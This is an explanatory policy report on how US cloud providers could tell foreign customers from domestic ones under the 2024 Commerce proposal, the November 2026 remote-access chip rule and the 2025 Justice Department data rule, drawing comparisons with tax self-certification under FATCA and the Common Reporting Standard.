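# Telling foreign cloud customers from domestic ones without verifying everyone

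## The duty to identify foreign cloud customers

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and network capacity over the internet. Some existing and proposed rules require them to verify, report or restrict their foreign customers but not their domestic ones. A foreign-only duty spares most domestic users from having to prove who they are, but the provider must first work out which customers are foreign. The fullest attempt to write such a duty is a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 and has apparently neither adopted nor withdrawn since.

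### Rented computing and its anonymous customers

The proposal concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents computing resources and chooses the operating system and applications to run on them, while the provider maintains the physical machines. A webmail user, by contrast, uses a finished program that another company runs. An IaaS customer can rent a virtual private server, which is part of a machine shared with others, or a whole "bare-metal" machine. Customers can also rent the specialized chips that train AI models.

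Large customers negotiate contracts with a sales team, but a small customer typically fills in a web form and can have a server running within minutes, without speaking to anyone. When the department asked in 2021 how providers identify their customers, commenters replied that the industry collects no uniform set of data before opening an account. Providers normally require an email address and a payment method, according to the summary of those replies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice of the proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A provider learns from these that somebody can receive email and pay, but not who that person is.

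The department's first reason for changing this is hacking. Foreign attackers have rented American servers to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure. They can then abandon those servers and quickly rent others, which makes them hard to track. Tracking is harder still when they rent through a reseller, which opens an account with a US provider and rents the capacity to its own customers. If a foreign reseller keeps no record of those customers, investigators who go to court for a name may find that nobody has it. The department therefore wanted the duty partly to ensure that customer records exist before investigators need them.

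AI training later became a second reason. The department worried that foreign actors could rent large computing clusters to train models that assist or automate cyberattacks, and it wanted to know who was doing such training.

### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to issue the regulations that became the 2024 proposal, mainly to make US IaaS providers verify the identity of foreign persons who open or maintain accounts. It also let the secretary exempt providers that follow good security practices, and it authorized two "special measures". The secretary could block or put conditions on accounts for people in a foreign jurisdiction where many people offer or obtain US cloud services for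 malicious use, or on accounts for a particular foreign person with a record of such conduct.

The order rests largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US economic sanctions. That act gives the president power over transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, which helps explain why the order covers only foreign customers.

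On September 24, 2021, the department published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask questions before it drafts a rule. The 21 comments it received generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, which goes further than the order does. Some commenters doubted that any such rule would work, because malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity checks. Others asked for a "risk-based" approach that each provider could adapt to its own services and to new threats. Most expected compliance to be costly, and some warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to providers based outside the United States.

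President Biden widened the project on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110 on AI. Cloud providers were to report to the department whenever a foreign person transacted with them to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. They were also to make their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign users.

The department combined both orders in the proposed rule of January 29, 2024 and took comments until April 29. It defined IaaS broadly, including free trials, content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services and domain name resolution. It excluded domain name registration because the registrar supplies no computing resource. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that the definition "Lacks a Coherent and Rational Scope". The broad definition makes customers harder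 to sort, because a company that sells cheap or free services to a very large number of people has far less contact with each one than a company that leases out whole machines.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This removed the presidential instruction for the AI training reports and the reseller checks. Executive Order 13984, which provides the basis for verifying foreign customers, remained in place.

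### Collecting and verifying

Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a procedure for finding out who its customers are. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* (Slack, Duffy and colleagues) compares the proposal to the "know your customer" rules that banks have long worked under. One large difference is that a US bank verifies everyone who opens an account, so it does not have to decide first whether the customer is foreign.

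The cloud proposal depends on the distinction between collecting information, which means recording what the customer states, and verifying it, which means checking that statement against independent evidence. If a new customer types in a name and a street address in Ohio, the provider collects them by storing them, even if the address is false. To verify them, it has to compare them with evidence such as a driver's license or a credit bureau's file.

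In its explanation of the rule, the department put the line between foreign and domestic customers at this point. Providers would collect a minimum set of data from all prospective customers:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses (the numerical addresses of internet connections) from which the customer uses or administers the account

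Providers would then verify the identity of foreign customers only, those who are not "US persons" under the proposal's definition. An American's account would not need verification unless it gained a foreign beneficial owner or someone resold part of it to a foreign person. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of its ownership interests. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to ask about its beneficial owners. The department chose not to require national identification numbers because it considered checking them unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

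The proposal lets each provider choose how to verify customers, as long as it can form a "reasonable belief" that it knows their true identity. The provider may rely on documents, other sources or both, but its procedures must suit its size, products and risks. The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, also requires the provider to decide in advance when it will refuse an account, what a customer may do while checks are pending, and when it will close an account it could not verify. Legitimate customers who fail the check must have some form of redress. The provider would have to keep its records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

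Commenters had asked for this flexibility in 2021, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the proposal gives too little guidance on what a compliant risk-based program would contain. A provider that guesses wrong could face a civil penalty, which Slack and colleagues put at a maximum of $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before adjustment for inflation. Willful violations could bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

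Providers would also certify their CIPs to the department every year, require each foreign reseller to run a CIP of its own, and cut off within 30 days any reseller that did not. They would report foreign customers' large AI training runs as well. All of these duties depend on the same classification, because a provider must identify a customer or reseller as foreign before it can report the customer's training run or police the reseller.

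### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The 2024 proposal appears to be still pending. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the text collected in March 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) covers rulemaking through June 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency responsible for the proposal, and looks ahead to the rest of the year, but does not mention the proposal. This omission is weak evidence, because the review is about export controls and the customer identification rule is not one. Still, there is no known final rule or formal withdrawal. If the proposal is still pending, American cloud providers have no general federal duty to run a CIP, although they remain subject to sanctions and export-control law.

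Congress and the bureau have meanwhile turned to a different worry, that Chinese companies rent the advanced chips they cannot buy. Since 2022 the bureau has restricted shipments of high-end AI chips to China, but renting time on the same chips in a data center elsewhere generally fell outside those controls. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau concluded that a company supplying computing capacity is not the "exporter" of what its users produce with it. The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, estimates that rented computing could add at least 60 percent to China's supply in 2026.

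The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau power to regulate this kind of access. The House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22. A companion bill from Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate had not voted by July 30, 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), dated that day, gave the bill a meaningful chance and said it might pass as part of the annual defense authorization act.

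The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it, contains no identification program and leaves the bureau to decide which items and users need a license. But it too applies only to foreigners. It defines remote access as access "by a foreign person" over a network to an item subject to US jurisdiction, from a different location than the item. The definition extends to access on a "negligent basis". If the bureau used its power to require licenses, providers would have a strong reason to look for signs that a customer is foreign. Latham & Watkins already advise companies to consider screening customers and checking the location of IP addresses.

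A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed on June 26, 2026. Sponsored by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

The bureau then issued an interim final rule in November 2026 without waiting for Congress, effective on publication in the Federal Register. The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It is separate from the 2024 proposal and uses a different test to sort customers.

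### Recognizing a foreigner before checking one

A duty that covers only foreign customers requires the provider to know which customers are foreign. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider first has to determine whether a potential customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, then apply the full verification procedure to those who are not. The department asked commenters whether the minimum data set would let providers "accurately distinguish" foreign customers from others, and what providers should collect if it would not.

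Sign-up details may not reliably show whether a customer is foreign, because the customer supplies the name, postal address, email address and telephone number, and chooses how to pay and which internet connection to use. An honest customer in Toronto will enter a Canadian address, and the provider will correctly treat that person as foreign and ask for proof of identity. A foreign hacker who wants to avoid that request has good reason to look American at sign-up. If the provider accepts the appearance, it classes the hacker as domestic and never asks for proof.

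The provider will therefore tend to miss the people the department designed the rule to identify, while honest foreigners do the paperwork. It could catch more impostors by demanding evidence from everyone who claims to be American, but it would then be verifying its domestic customers too. How far it can avoid that depends on how much it can learn about a customer's status from the information available at sign-up, and on how the law defines "foreign".

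## Deciding who counts as foreign

American law has no single definition of a foreign customer. The 2024 cloud proposal, the chip export rule of November 2026 and a 2025 Justice Department rule on personal data each define the term differently, so a company can be domestic under one and foreign under another. The definition also determines what evidence a provider needs. For example, a passport can establish a person's citizenship but not where a company has its headquarters.

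### Citizens, residents and anyone on US soil

Under the 2024 proposal, a customer is foreign if it is not a US person. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to count as US persons:

- US citizens
- lawful permanent residents (green card holders)
- entities organized under the laws of the United States or any jurisdiction within it, including their foreign branches
- any person located in the United States

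Meeting one of these conditions is enough. A US citizen who has lived in Berlin for twenty years is a US person, and so is a French tourist spending a week in New York. Anyone in the United States qualifies, regardless of length of stay or immigration status. A Chinese student in Ohio without a green card is therefore a US person during the semester but becomes foreign after flying home for the summer, even if nothing about the student's cloud account changes.

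The cloud proposal is aimed at foreign hackers, but it treats a tourist in the United States as domestic. Its definition is nearly identical to one in US sanctions regulations, which use it to establish who has to obey them. Including everyone on American soil makes sense for that purpose, but in the cloud proposal the definition also determines who does not have to be verified.

For a company, the place where it is legally organized matters more than where its staff work. A branch belongs to the same legal entity as its head office, so the Frankfurt branch of a Delaware company is a US person. A subsidiary is a separate entity, so a German GmbH is foreign even if the Delaware company owns all of it. When the department asked about the term in 2021, those who replied argued that it should not extend to the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud providers.

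### Foreign owners of American companies

A foreigner can still be subject to the verification procedure as a beneficial owner of an American company, meaning an individual who controls it or holds at least 25 percent of it. The same four conditions determine whether a beneficial owner is a US person. A French citizen who owns 30 percent of a Delaware company is a foreign beneficial owner if she lives in Lyon, but not if she lives in Boston.

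The 25 percent threshold applies to each owner individually. If five people in Lyon each hold 20 percent of a Delaware company, none of them qualifies through shareholding, although foreigners own the whole company. Any of them who runs the business would probably still qualify through substantial control. That test has no percentage threshold, and a provider cannot determine who meets it from a list of shareholders.

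Only individuals can be beneficial owners. If a company in Shenzhen owns all of a Delaware subsidiary, the provider has to identify the people who control the subsidiary or hold a large enough stake in it through the parent, and cannot list the parent itself as the owner. If those people are in China and are neither US citizens nor green card holders, they are foreign, and the provider would have to verify them even though its customer is an American company.

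### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19 and added § 744.24 to the US export regulations. Its main provision, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that will serve certain foreign-based entities. These are entities that are headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent company is. The provision does not directly require a license for renting computing power. Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, includes China (which for export purposes includes Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea.

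Most foreign customers do not meet this test, including, for example, a French bank with no Chinese parent. A Delaware company set up by a Chinese group does meet it. The, place of incorporation does not settle the matter, since several of China's largest technology groups have their top holding company in the Cayman Islands and run their business from the mainland. The test appears not to cover individuals who rent for themselves, because it refers to entities and companies with headquarters. However, the rule does cover a person renting on behalf of a Chinese company, because it applies to direct and indirect access "to or for" such a company.

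The bureau took the headquarters test from its controls on chip shipments, where the test has applied since November 17, 2023. It had moved part of that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era licensing scheme. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters later asked whether the headquarters test still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in China needs a license for the chips, even though Singapore is not in D:5.

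The November rule also uses the location of headquarters to decide who is exempt. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exemption requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

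### Which data centers the November rule reaches

The license requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, although Stan describes it as applying to any data center, anywhere, and the bureau's own explanation refers to data centers "wherever located". The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country, so a chip sold in California and installed in Virginia has not gone through any of the three.

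The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to data centers in third countries. The rule most plausibly covers data centers outside the United States, whoever owns them. An American provider would then have to apply the customer test at its site in Japan but not at its site in Virginia, even if the same Beijing company rents from both. The Remote Access Security Act, if it passes, would let the bureau close this gap.

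The rule applies only above a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that an operator has to add up such access across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources and balance work as one unit. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, which requires knowing which customers those are.

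If a data center begins serving enough customers of this kind after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a license at that point. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already providing such services when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may face export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

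The new rule is a considerable change for data center operators. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that in 2014 the bureau reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that export rules do not cover rented computing. It concludes that the new rule materially narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

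### What a provider must know, and how hard it must look

The license requirement depends on what a company knows at the time of the transaction. In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning others.

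Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data center operator in Japan. If the operator's business plan lists a Beijing company's subsidiary as its main tenant, the exporter has knowledge and needs a license. If the plan leaves the main tenant blank and the exporter doesn't ask because it suspects the answer, it probably also has knowledge. If the operator has no such customer at the time of the sale but signs one a year later, the exporter had no knowledge when it sold the chips, and the duty falls on the operator.

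Under the bureau's general guidance, an exporter that finds no warning signs may normally rely on what its customer says. The November rule appears to demand more. According to its summary, data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip foundries must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

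For a cloud provider, this means tracing the ownership of the company that signs the contract up to a parent that has no parent of its own, then finding out where that parent is headquartered. Since the rule covers indirect access, the provider also has reason to ask whether the customer will pass the computing power on to someone else. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) had already advised chip exporters in June to carry out "ultimate beneficial ownership analysis" across their customer base, wherever the customers operate.

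A search for a company's beneficial owner can give the wrong answer about where it is headquartered, and vice versa. A large listed company run from Shenzhen may have no shareholder with 25 percent, but it clearly meets the headquarters test. A Toronto company whose sole owner lives in Shanghai has a Chinese beneficial owner, but it does not meet the test if it has no parent company and is actually headquartered in Toronto. The duty to look for ownership or control would still lead a careful provider to the Shanghai owner, and the provider would then have good reason to check whether anyone actually runs the business from Toronto.

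### Residence and ownership in the data security rule

The Department of Justice (2025) wrote its data security rule for a different purpose, to stop certain countries from obtaining bulk sensitive personal data about Americans or data related to the US government. The rule took effect on April 8, 2025. It prohibits or restricts transactions that could give those countries, or "covered persons" connected with them, access to such data, such as selling the data or hiring a vendor or employee who would handle it. Renting a server to a foreign customer does not by itself fall under the rule, so the rule does not require cloud providers to sort all their customers. It is useful here because it is in force and contains the most detailed of the three definitions.

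The rule named six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. A foreign person can be a covered person in any of these ways:

- an entity organized under the laws of a country of concern, or with its principal place of business there
- an entity in which countries of concern or other covered persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly
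- an individual who works, as an employee or contractor, for a country of concern or a covered entity
- an individual who resides primarily in a country of concern

The Attorney General can also designate any person, wherever located, on grounds that include acting for a country of concern or being subject to its control or direction.

Foreign citizenship is not on this list. A French citizen who lives mainly in Moscow is covered. A Russian citizen who lives mainly in France is not, unless he works for a covered person or the Attorney General designates him. An engineer in Paris who works for a Shenzhen company is covered because of her employer, whatever her citizenship.

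American citizenship matters because the four categories apply only to foreign persons. The Department of Justice defines a US person much as the cloud proposal does. Both definitions include any person in the United States, but the Department's also adds refugees and people with asylum. The four categories therefore exclude a US citizen living in Beijing, a Chinese citizen living in Ohio, and a company organized solely under US law, even if a Chinese parent owns all of it.

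Unlike the proposal's 25 percent threshold, the ownership calculation adds owners' stakes together. If two residents of Beijing each own a quarter of a Singapore company, their combined 50 percent makes the company a covered person. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. If a Chinese company owns half of a Singapore company, which owns half of a Dutch company, the Dutch company is covered too, although the Chinese company's economic share in it is only 25 percent.

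### Seven customers under the three tests

The table applies each definition to seven customers. It assumes that:

- the student and the tourist are not US citizens or green card holders
- the 30 percent shareholder is an individual who lives abroad
- the Chinese parents own their subsidiaries outright
- the Attorney General has not designated anyone
- every customer rents for its own use

Under the November 2026 rule, "caught" means the customer meets the headquarters test. Whether anyone then needs a license also depends on the data center's location and the amount of computing power.

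| Customer | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 chip rule | 2025 data security rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese student in Ohio | US person, through presence | Not caught: an individual has no headquarters | Not covered: a US person while in the country |
| US citizen in Berlin | US person, through citizenship | Not caught | Not covered: a US person |
| Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm | US person, but probably with foreign beneficial owners to verify | Caught: ultimate parent in China | Not covered: organized under US law |
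| Delaware company, run from the US, with a 30 percent foreign shareholder | US person, with a foreign beneficial owner to verify | Not caught: no parent in D:5 or Macau | Not covered: organized under US law |
| Singapore company with a Chinese parent | Foreign | Caught: ultimate parent in China | Covered: a Chinese company owns at least half |
| French tourist in New York | US person, through presence | Not caught | Not covered: a US person while in the country |
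| Foreign branch of a US company | US person: the definition includes foreign branches | Not caught: headquarters in the US | Not covered: a US person |

Only the Singapore company counts as foreign under all three definitions. They differ most on the Delaware subsidiary of the Shenzhen firm. The November rule treats it like its parent, the data security rule treats it as American, and the cloud proposal would treat it as American but require the provider to look for the people behind it. A provider with a single "foreign" field in its customer database would get at least one of these classifications wrong.

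Once the tourist returns to Paris, the cloud proposal would treat him as foreign, but he is still not a covered person under the data security rule unless he works for one. If the student spends the summer in Shanghai, the cloud proposal would treat her as foreign for those months. She also becomes a foreign person under the data security rule when she leaves the United States, but whether she is a covered person depends on where she primarily resides. If she spends most of the year in Ohio, she has a good argument that she does not primarily reside in China.

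### Which signal bears on which part

IP location bears directly on only one of the conditions, presence in the United States. An IP address from an internet provider in Columbus is some evidence that the person using the account is in Ohio. It is not evidence of citizenship, since people can be outside their own country, like the US citizen in Berlin and the French tourist in New York. IP location has even less bearing on the headquarters test, since the Singapore company's staff will normally connect from Singapore.

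A US passport shows that its holder is a US citizen, and a green card shows permanent residence. A Chinese passport does not show that its holder is foreign under the cloud proposal, because the holder may have a green card or be in the United States. For the data security rule, an individual's current home address and employer are more useful evidence, but a typical passport lists neither.

A certificate of incorporation shows where a company is legally organized. If that is Delaware, for example, the certificate is enough to establish that the company itself is a US person under the cloud proposal. It does not list everyone who controls the company or show where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. To establish those facts, a provider needs shareholder records, group accounts or a statement from the customer, and it may need them for several companies in an ownership chain. A billing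 address can support a claim about residence or the location of an office, but it is not a legal condition in any of the three tests.

No single signal covers every part of any of these tests, but it is easier to show that a customer is domestic than that he is foreign. Meeting any one of the proposal's four conditions is enough to count as domestic, so a genuine US passport would settle the status of an individual who rents for himself. To conclude that an individual is foreign, the provider has to rule out citizenship, permanent residence and presence in the United States, and no ordinary document does all of that. The customer normally knows whether each of these applies, so the easiest way for a provider to find out is to ask.

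## Asking customers to declare their status

A provider can ask customers their status in a single question on its sign-up form. The customer ticks a box to declare that they are a US person, or signs a longer statement. The provider needs no outside data and almost no staff time to process the answer.

Few customers know what "US person" means in law. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, a French tourist in New York is a US person but would probably say "no" if asked. A provider would get more accurate answers by asking separately about citizenship, permanent residence and current location. A company would have to state where it is organized and whether it has any foreign beneficial owners, and the employee who opens the account may not know these things.

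Asking customers to declare whether they are foreign or domestic lets a provider sort the honest ones at very little cost. It also gives the provider a dated record to compare with later information or show to a regulator. If a customer knowingly gives a false answer, the provider can close the account for breach of contract, and the lie may be a crime, depending on the law.

A provider cannot tell from a declaration alone whether it is true. Suppose 10,000 people sign up, of whom 7,000 are US persons, 2,990 are honest foreigners and 10 are foreign hackers who want to avoid an identity check. The honest foreigners declare themselves foreign and go on to verification. The other 7,010, including all 10 hackers, declare themselves domestic. Customers have little reason to pretend to be foreign, so the provider can usually believe a "foreign" answer. A "domestic" answer is much weaker evidence,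 because a hacker would give it too.

### Forms W-9 and W-8BEN

US tax law has long relied on declarations of this kind. A company that pays dividends, royalties or certain other income from US sources must generally withhold 30 percent if the recipient is foreign, so it asks recipients to declare their status on a form. A US person completes Form W-9, which includes a taxpayer identification number (for most individuals, their Social Security number). A foreign individual completes Form W-8BEN, and a foreign company usually completes Form W-8BEN-E. Signers certify the forms under penalties of perjury, so a deliberate lie can be a crime.

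The payer keeps the W-8 forms in its own records and does not send them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. If it has no valid form, it must follow official rules for presuming whether the recipient is American or foreign. A payer that has no form and fails to withhold as those rules require may owe the tax itself, at 30 percent or in some cases 24 percent, according to the IRS's instructions for requesters of the W-8 forms (2022). The payer and the recipient therefore both have a financial reason to complete the paperwork.

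Claiming to be American on a tax form also has consequences. The payer generally reports the income to the IRS under the number on the W-9, and the IRS can check whether the name and number match. If either is missing or incorrect, the payer may have to withhold tax, as the IRS's *Backup Withholding For Missing and Incorrect Name/TIN(s)* explains. A customer who ticked a cloud provider's "US person" box would not have to give such a number, because the Commerce Department chose not to require national identification numbers.

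A cloud provider could not simply reuse the tax forms, because tax law defines a US person differently. For example, a foreign student in the United States can be a "nonresident alien" for tax purposes. The IRS's *Direct account holders* tells payers that a US address alone does not invalidate a W-8 from someone on a student visa, if the student can show this status. The Chinese student in Ohio could therefore truthfully sign a tax form as a foreigner and tick "US person" for her cloud account.

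### When a payer may not rely on a form

A payer may normally accept the information on a form unless it knows or has "reason to know" that the information is wrong. Under the general test in the IRS's *Reason to know*, a payer has reason to know if the facts known to it would make a "reasonably prudent person" in its position question the claim. A form fails this test if it is incomplete on a relevant point, contradicts itself or conflicts with the payer's other records.

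For banks and certain other financial firms, the rules list the specific circumstances that count as reason to doubt a form. A bank has reason to doubt a W-8BEN if, for example, its records show a current US address or a US place of birth for the customer. It can still accept the form if it obtains further evidence. If the customer has a mailing address in Chicago, the bank can generally rely on the form once it has a written explanation from the customer and a document that supports foreign status and contains no US address.

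For other businesses, which have no such closed list, any fact they know can count against a form, and they must obtain new documentation rather than rely on an additional statement. If Congress or the Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for cloud providers, it would have to choose between these approaches. A closed list would make clear which details a provider must compare with the declaration. An open test would also catch unusual contradictions, but it might lead a cautious provider to question many genuine Americans.

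Neither version requires the payer to investigate every customer. The rule relies on information the payer already has, so it works better when the payer knows its customers well.

### The FATCA search for Americans

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and some hid money abroad. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which makes foreign banks look for Americans among their customers and report those customers' accounts. A cloud provider has a similar task, except that it must look for foreign customers. Banks that do not take part in FATCA can lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States.

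Many governments have signed agreements with the United States that set out how their banks should do this. The US Treasury's template is *Model 1 IGA Annex I* (2014), and Canada's version is part of the Government of Canada's *Canada–United States Enhanced Tax Information Exchange Agreement Implementation Act* (2014). For individuals whose accounts were already open when the Canadian rules took effect on July 1, 2014, a bank proceeds as follows:

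1. It sets aside accounts that held $50,000 or less on June 30, 2014. The limit is $250,000 for some insurance and annuity contracts.
2. For larger accounts of up to $1 million, it searches its electronic records for signs that the customer is American, known as "indicia".
3. For accounts above $1 million, it also searches recent paper files, unless its electronic records already cover the same information. It must also ask any manager assigned to the customer whether he or she knows the customer to be American.
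4. If it finds no sign, it does nothing more until the customer's circumstances change or a smaller account grows past $1 million.
5. If it finds a sign, it treats the account as American and reports it, unless it has or obtains evidence to the contrary.

The evidence needed depends on which sign of US status is present. In the table, "self-certification" means the customer's signed statement that they are neither a US citizen nor a US tax resident.

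| Sign in the bank's records | What allows the bank to treat the customer as non-American |
|---|---|
| Identification as a US citizen or resident | No listed exception |
| US place of birth | A self-certification, a foreign passport or similar identification, and either a certificate of loss of US nationality or a reasonable explanation |
| Current US mailing or home address | A self-certification and documentary evidence |
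| Current US telephone number | Both of these if the bank has only US numbers for the customer, or either one if it also has a foreign number |
| Standing instructions to transfer money to a US account | A self-certification and documentary evidence |
| Power of attorney or signing authority for someone with a US address | Either a self-certification or documentary evidence |
| An "in-care-of" or "hold mail" address as the only address on file | Either a self-certification or documentary evidence |

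For new accounts, the bank first asks the customer to certify whether he is a US tax resident, which for this purpose includes every US citizen. It then checks whether the answer is reasonable against the other information it collected, including identity documents. It can skip deposit accounts that hold no more than $50,000 at the end of the year. If it later has reason to know that the certification is wrong, it must obtain a new one or treat the account as a US account.

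Most customers don't have to prove anything under this procedure, because the bank asks for further evidence only when something in its records points to the United States. But the procedure misses US citizens whose records contain no such sign. A woman born in Toronto to American parents may be a US citizen, but if she has a Canadian address and telephone number, a search of her bank's records may not reveal this.

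The search of older accounts had an advantage over a new sign-up form because many customers had given their details before the list of signs existed, so they had less reason to tailor those details to the list. A hacker who signs up after a cloud rule takes effect can read the rule first and tailor the details to it.

### What US audits found

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reported in *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022) that the IRS received 34.2 million FATCA reports from foreign banks for the tax years 2016 to 2019. Only 44 percent contained a valid taxpayer number, while 48 percent had an invalid number and 7 percent had none. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had already found that missing and inaccurate numbers made it hard for the IRS to match the banks' reports with Americans' tax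 returns.

These figures show that a bank can correctly label an account as American without giving the government a reliable way to find its owner, but they do not measure how many customers lied. The IRS had temporarily excused many banks from obtaining taxpayer identification numbers for older accounts. For 2020 onward, it gave banks optional codes to explain a missing number, including one for customers whose only sign of being American was a US birthplace. TIGTA worried that the codes would encourage banks to keep leaving the number out.

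A later audit, TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), examined what happened to wealthy Americans who seemed not to have declared their foreign accounts. An IRS campaign compared banks' reports with the forms taxpayers must file themselves, and flagged 1,609 people for the tax years 2019 to 2021. Staff dropped 447 of them because of faulty data and concluded that 757 had complied by reporting the account on another form, which left 405, about a quarter of those flagged.

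The IRS examined only 12 of the 405, and five of those had to pay additional tax or penalties. It sent letters to 241 others but did not impose the initial $10,000 penalty on any of them. Officials blamed limited resources and competing priorities. By then the IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA.

The audit suggests that the threat of a penalty may be weak even when the government has a name, an account and a large sum of money to pursue. The banks had reported these accounts, so the audit is not evidence that customers deceived them. Neither audit measures how many Americans convinced their banks that they were not American, because the banks would not have reported those accounts.

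### Asking everyone under the Common Reporting Standard

The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD developed after FATCA, extended this kind of reporting to much of the world. More than 120 jurisdictions have committed to it, according to the OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings*. Banks in participating countries ask all new account holders where they are tax residents, then report the accounts of foreign residents so that governments can exchange the information. The standard has no minimum balance for individuals' accounts.

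With this change, the bank asks which country or countries a customer belongs to, instead of whether he belongs to one foreign group. Domestic customers have to answer too, so the bank does not have to guess whom to ask. A cloud provider could likewise require every customer to state a country of residence, although under the 2024 proposal it would also need to ask about citizenship and current location.

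The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) contains some evidence on how well banks do this. Tax authorities found around 1.9 million accounts that financial institutions had misreported or failed to report in 2022, and 1.8 million in 2023. Institutions report more than 165 million accounts a year, so the known errors amount to roughly 1 percent. The true rate may be higher, because authorities examined only some institutions in depth. The figures also do not separate false declarations from banks' own mistakes.

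In one jurisdiction, auditors who examined samples of accounts found some without the required self-certification. They found many more where the institution had a certification but had failed to make sure it was reasonable. Another jurisdiction, where many people hold more than one passport or work across a border, had to explain the residence rules to account holders, who often misunderstood them.

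The OECD also reports that "undocumented" accounts, for which a bank has no indication of where the customer is tax resident, fell from 1,033,899 in 2020 to 310,690 in the latest available data. Part of the fall was a correction, since many banks had wrongly counted every account without a self-certification as undocumented. Some jurisdictions still cannot punish customers who submit false self-certifications.

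### Cloud accounts without an identity check

Banks normally verify a customer's identity under money-laundering rules, so they can check the declaration against the customer's documents. If a customer says he is not American but has shown the bank a US passport, the bank can see the contradiction. A cloud provider that has only an email address and a payment method would rarely have reason to know that a declaration is false. A "reason to know" rule on its own would therefore give the provider an incentive to collect less information.

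The minimum data set in the 2024 proposal would help providers catch some false declarations. If a customer declares himself a US person but gives an address and telephone number in Shanghai, the provider has a reason to ask for proof, though it should not assume he is lying, since US citizens live in Shanghai too. If he gives an Ohio address instead, it matches his declaration, but the provider has verified neither.

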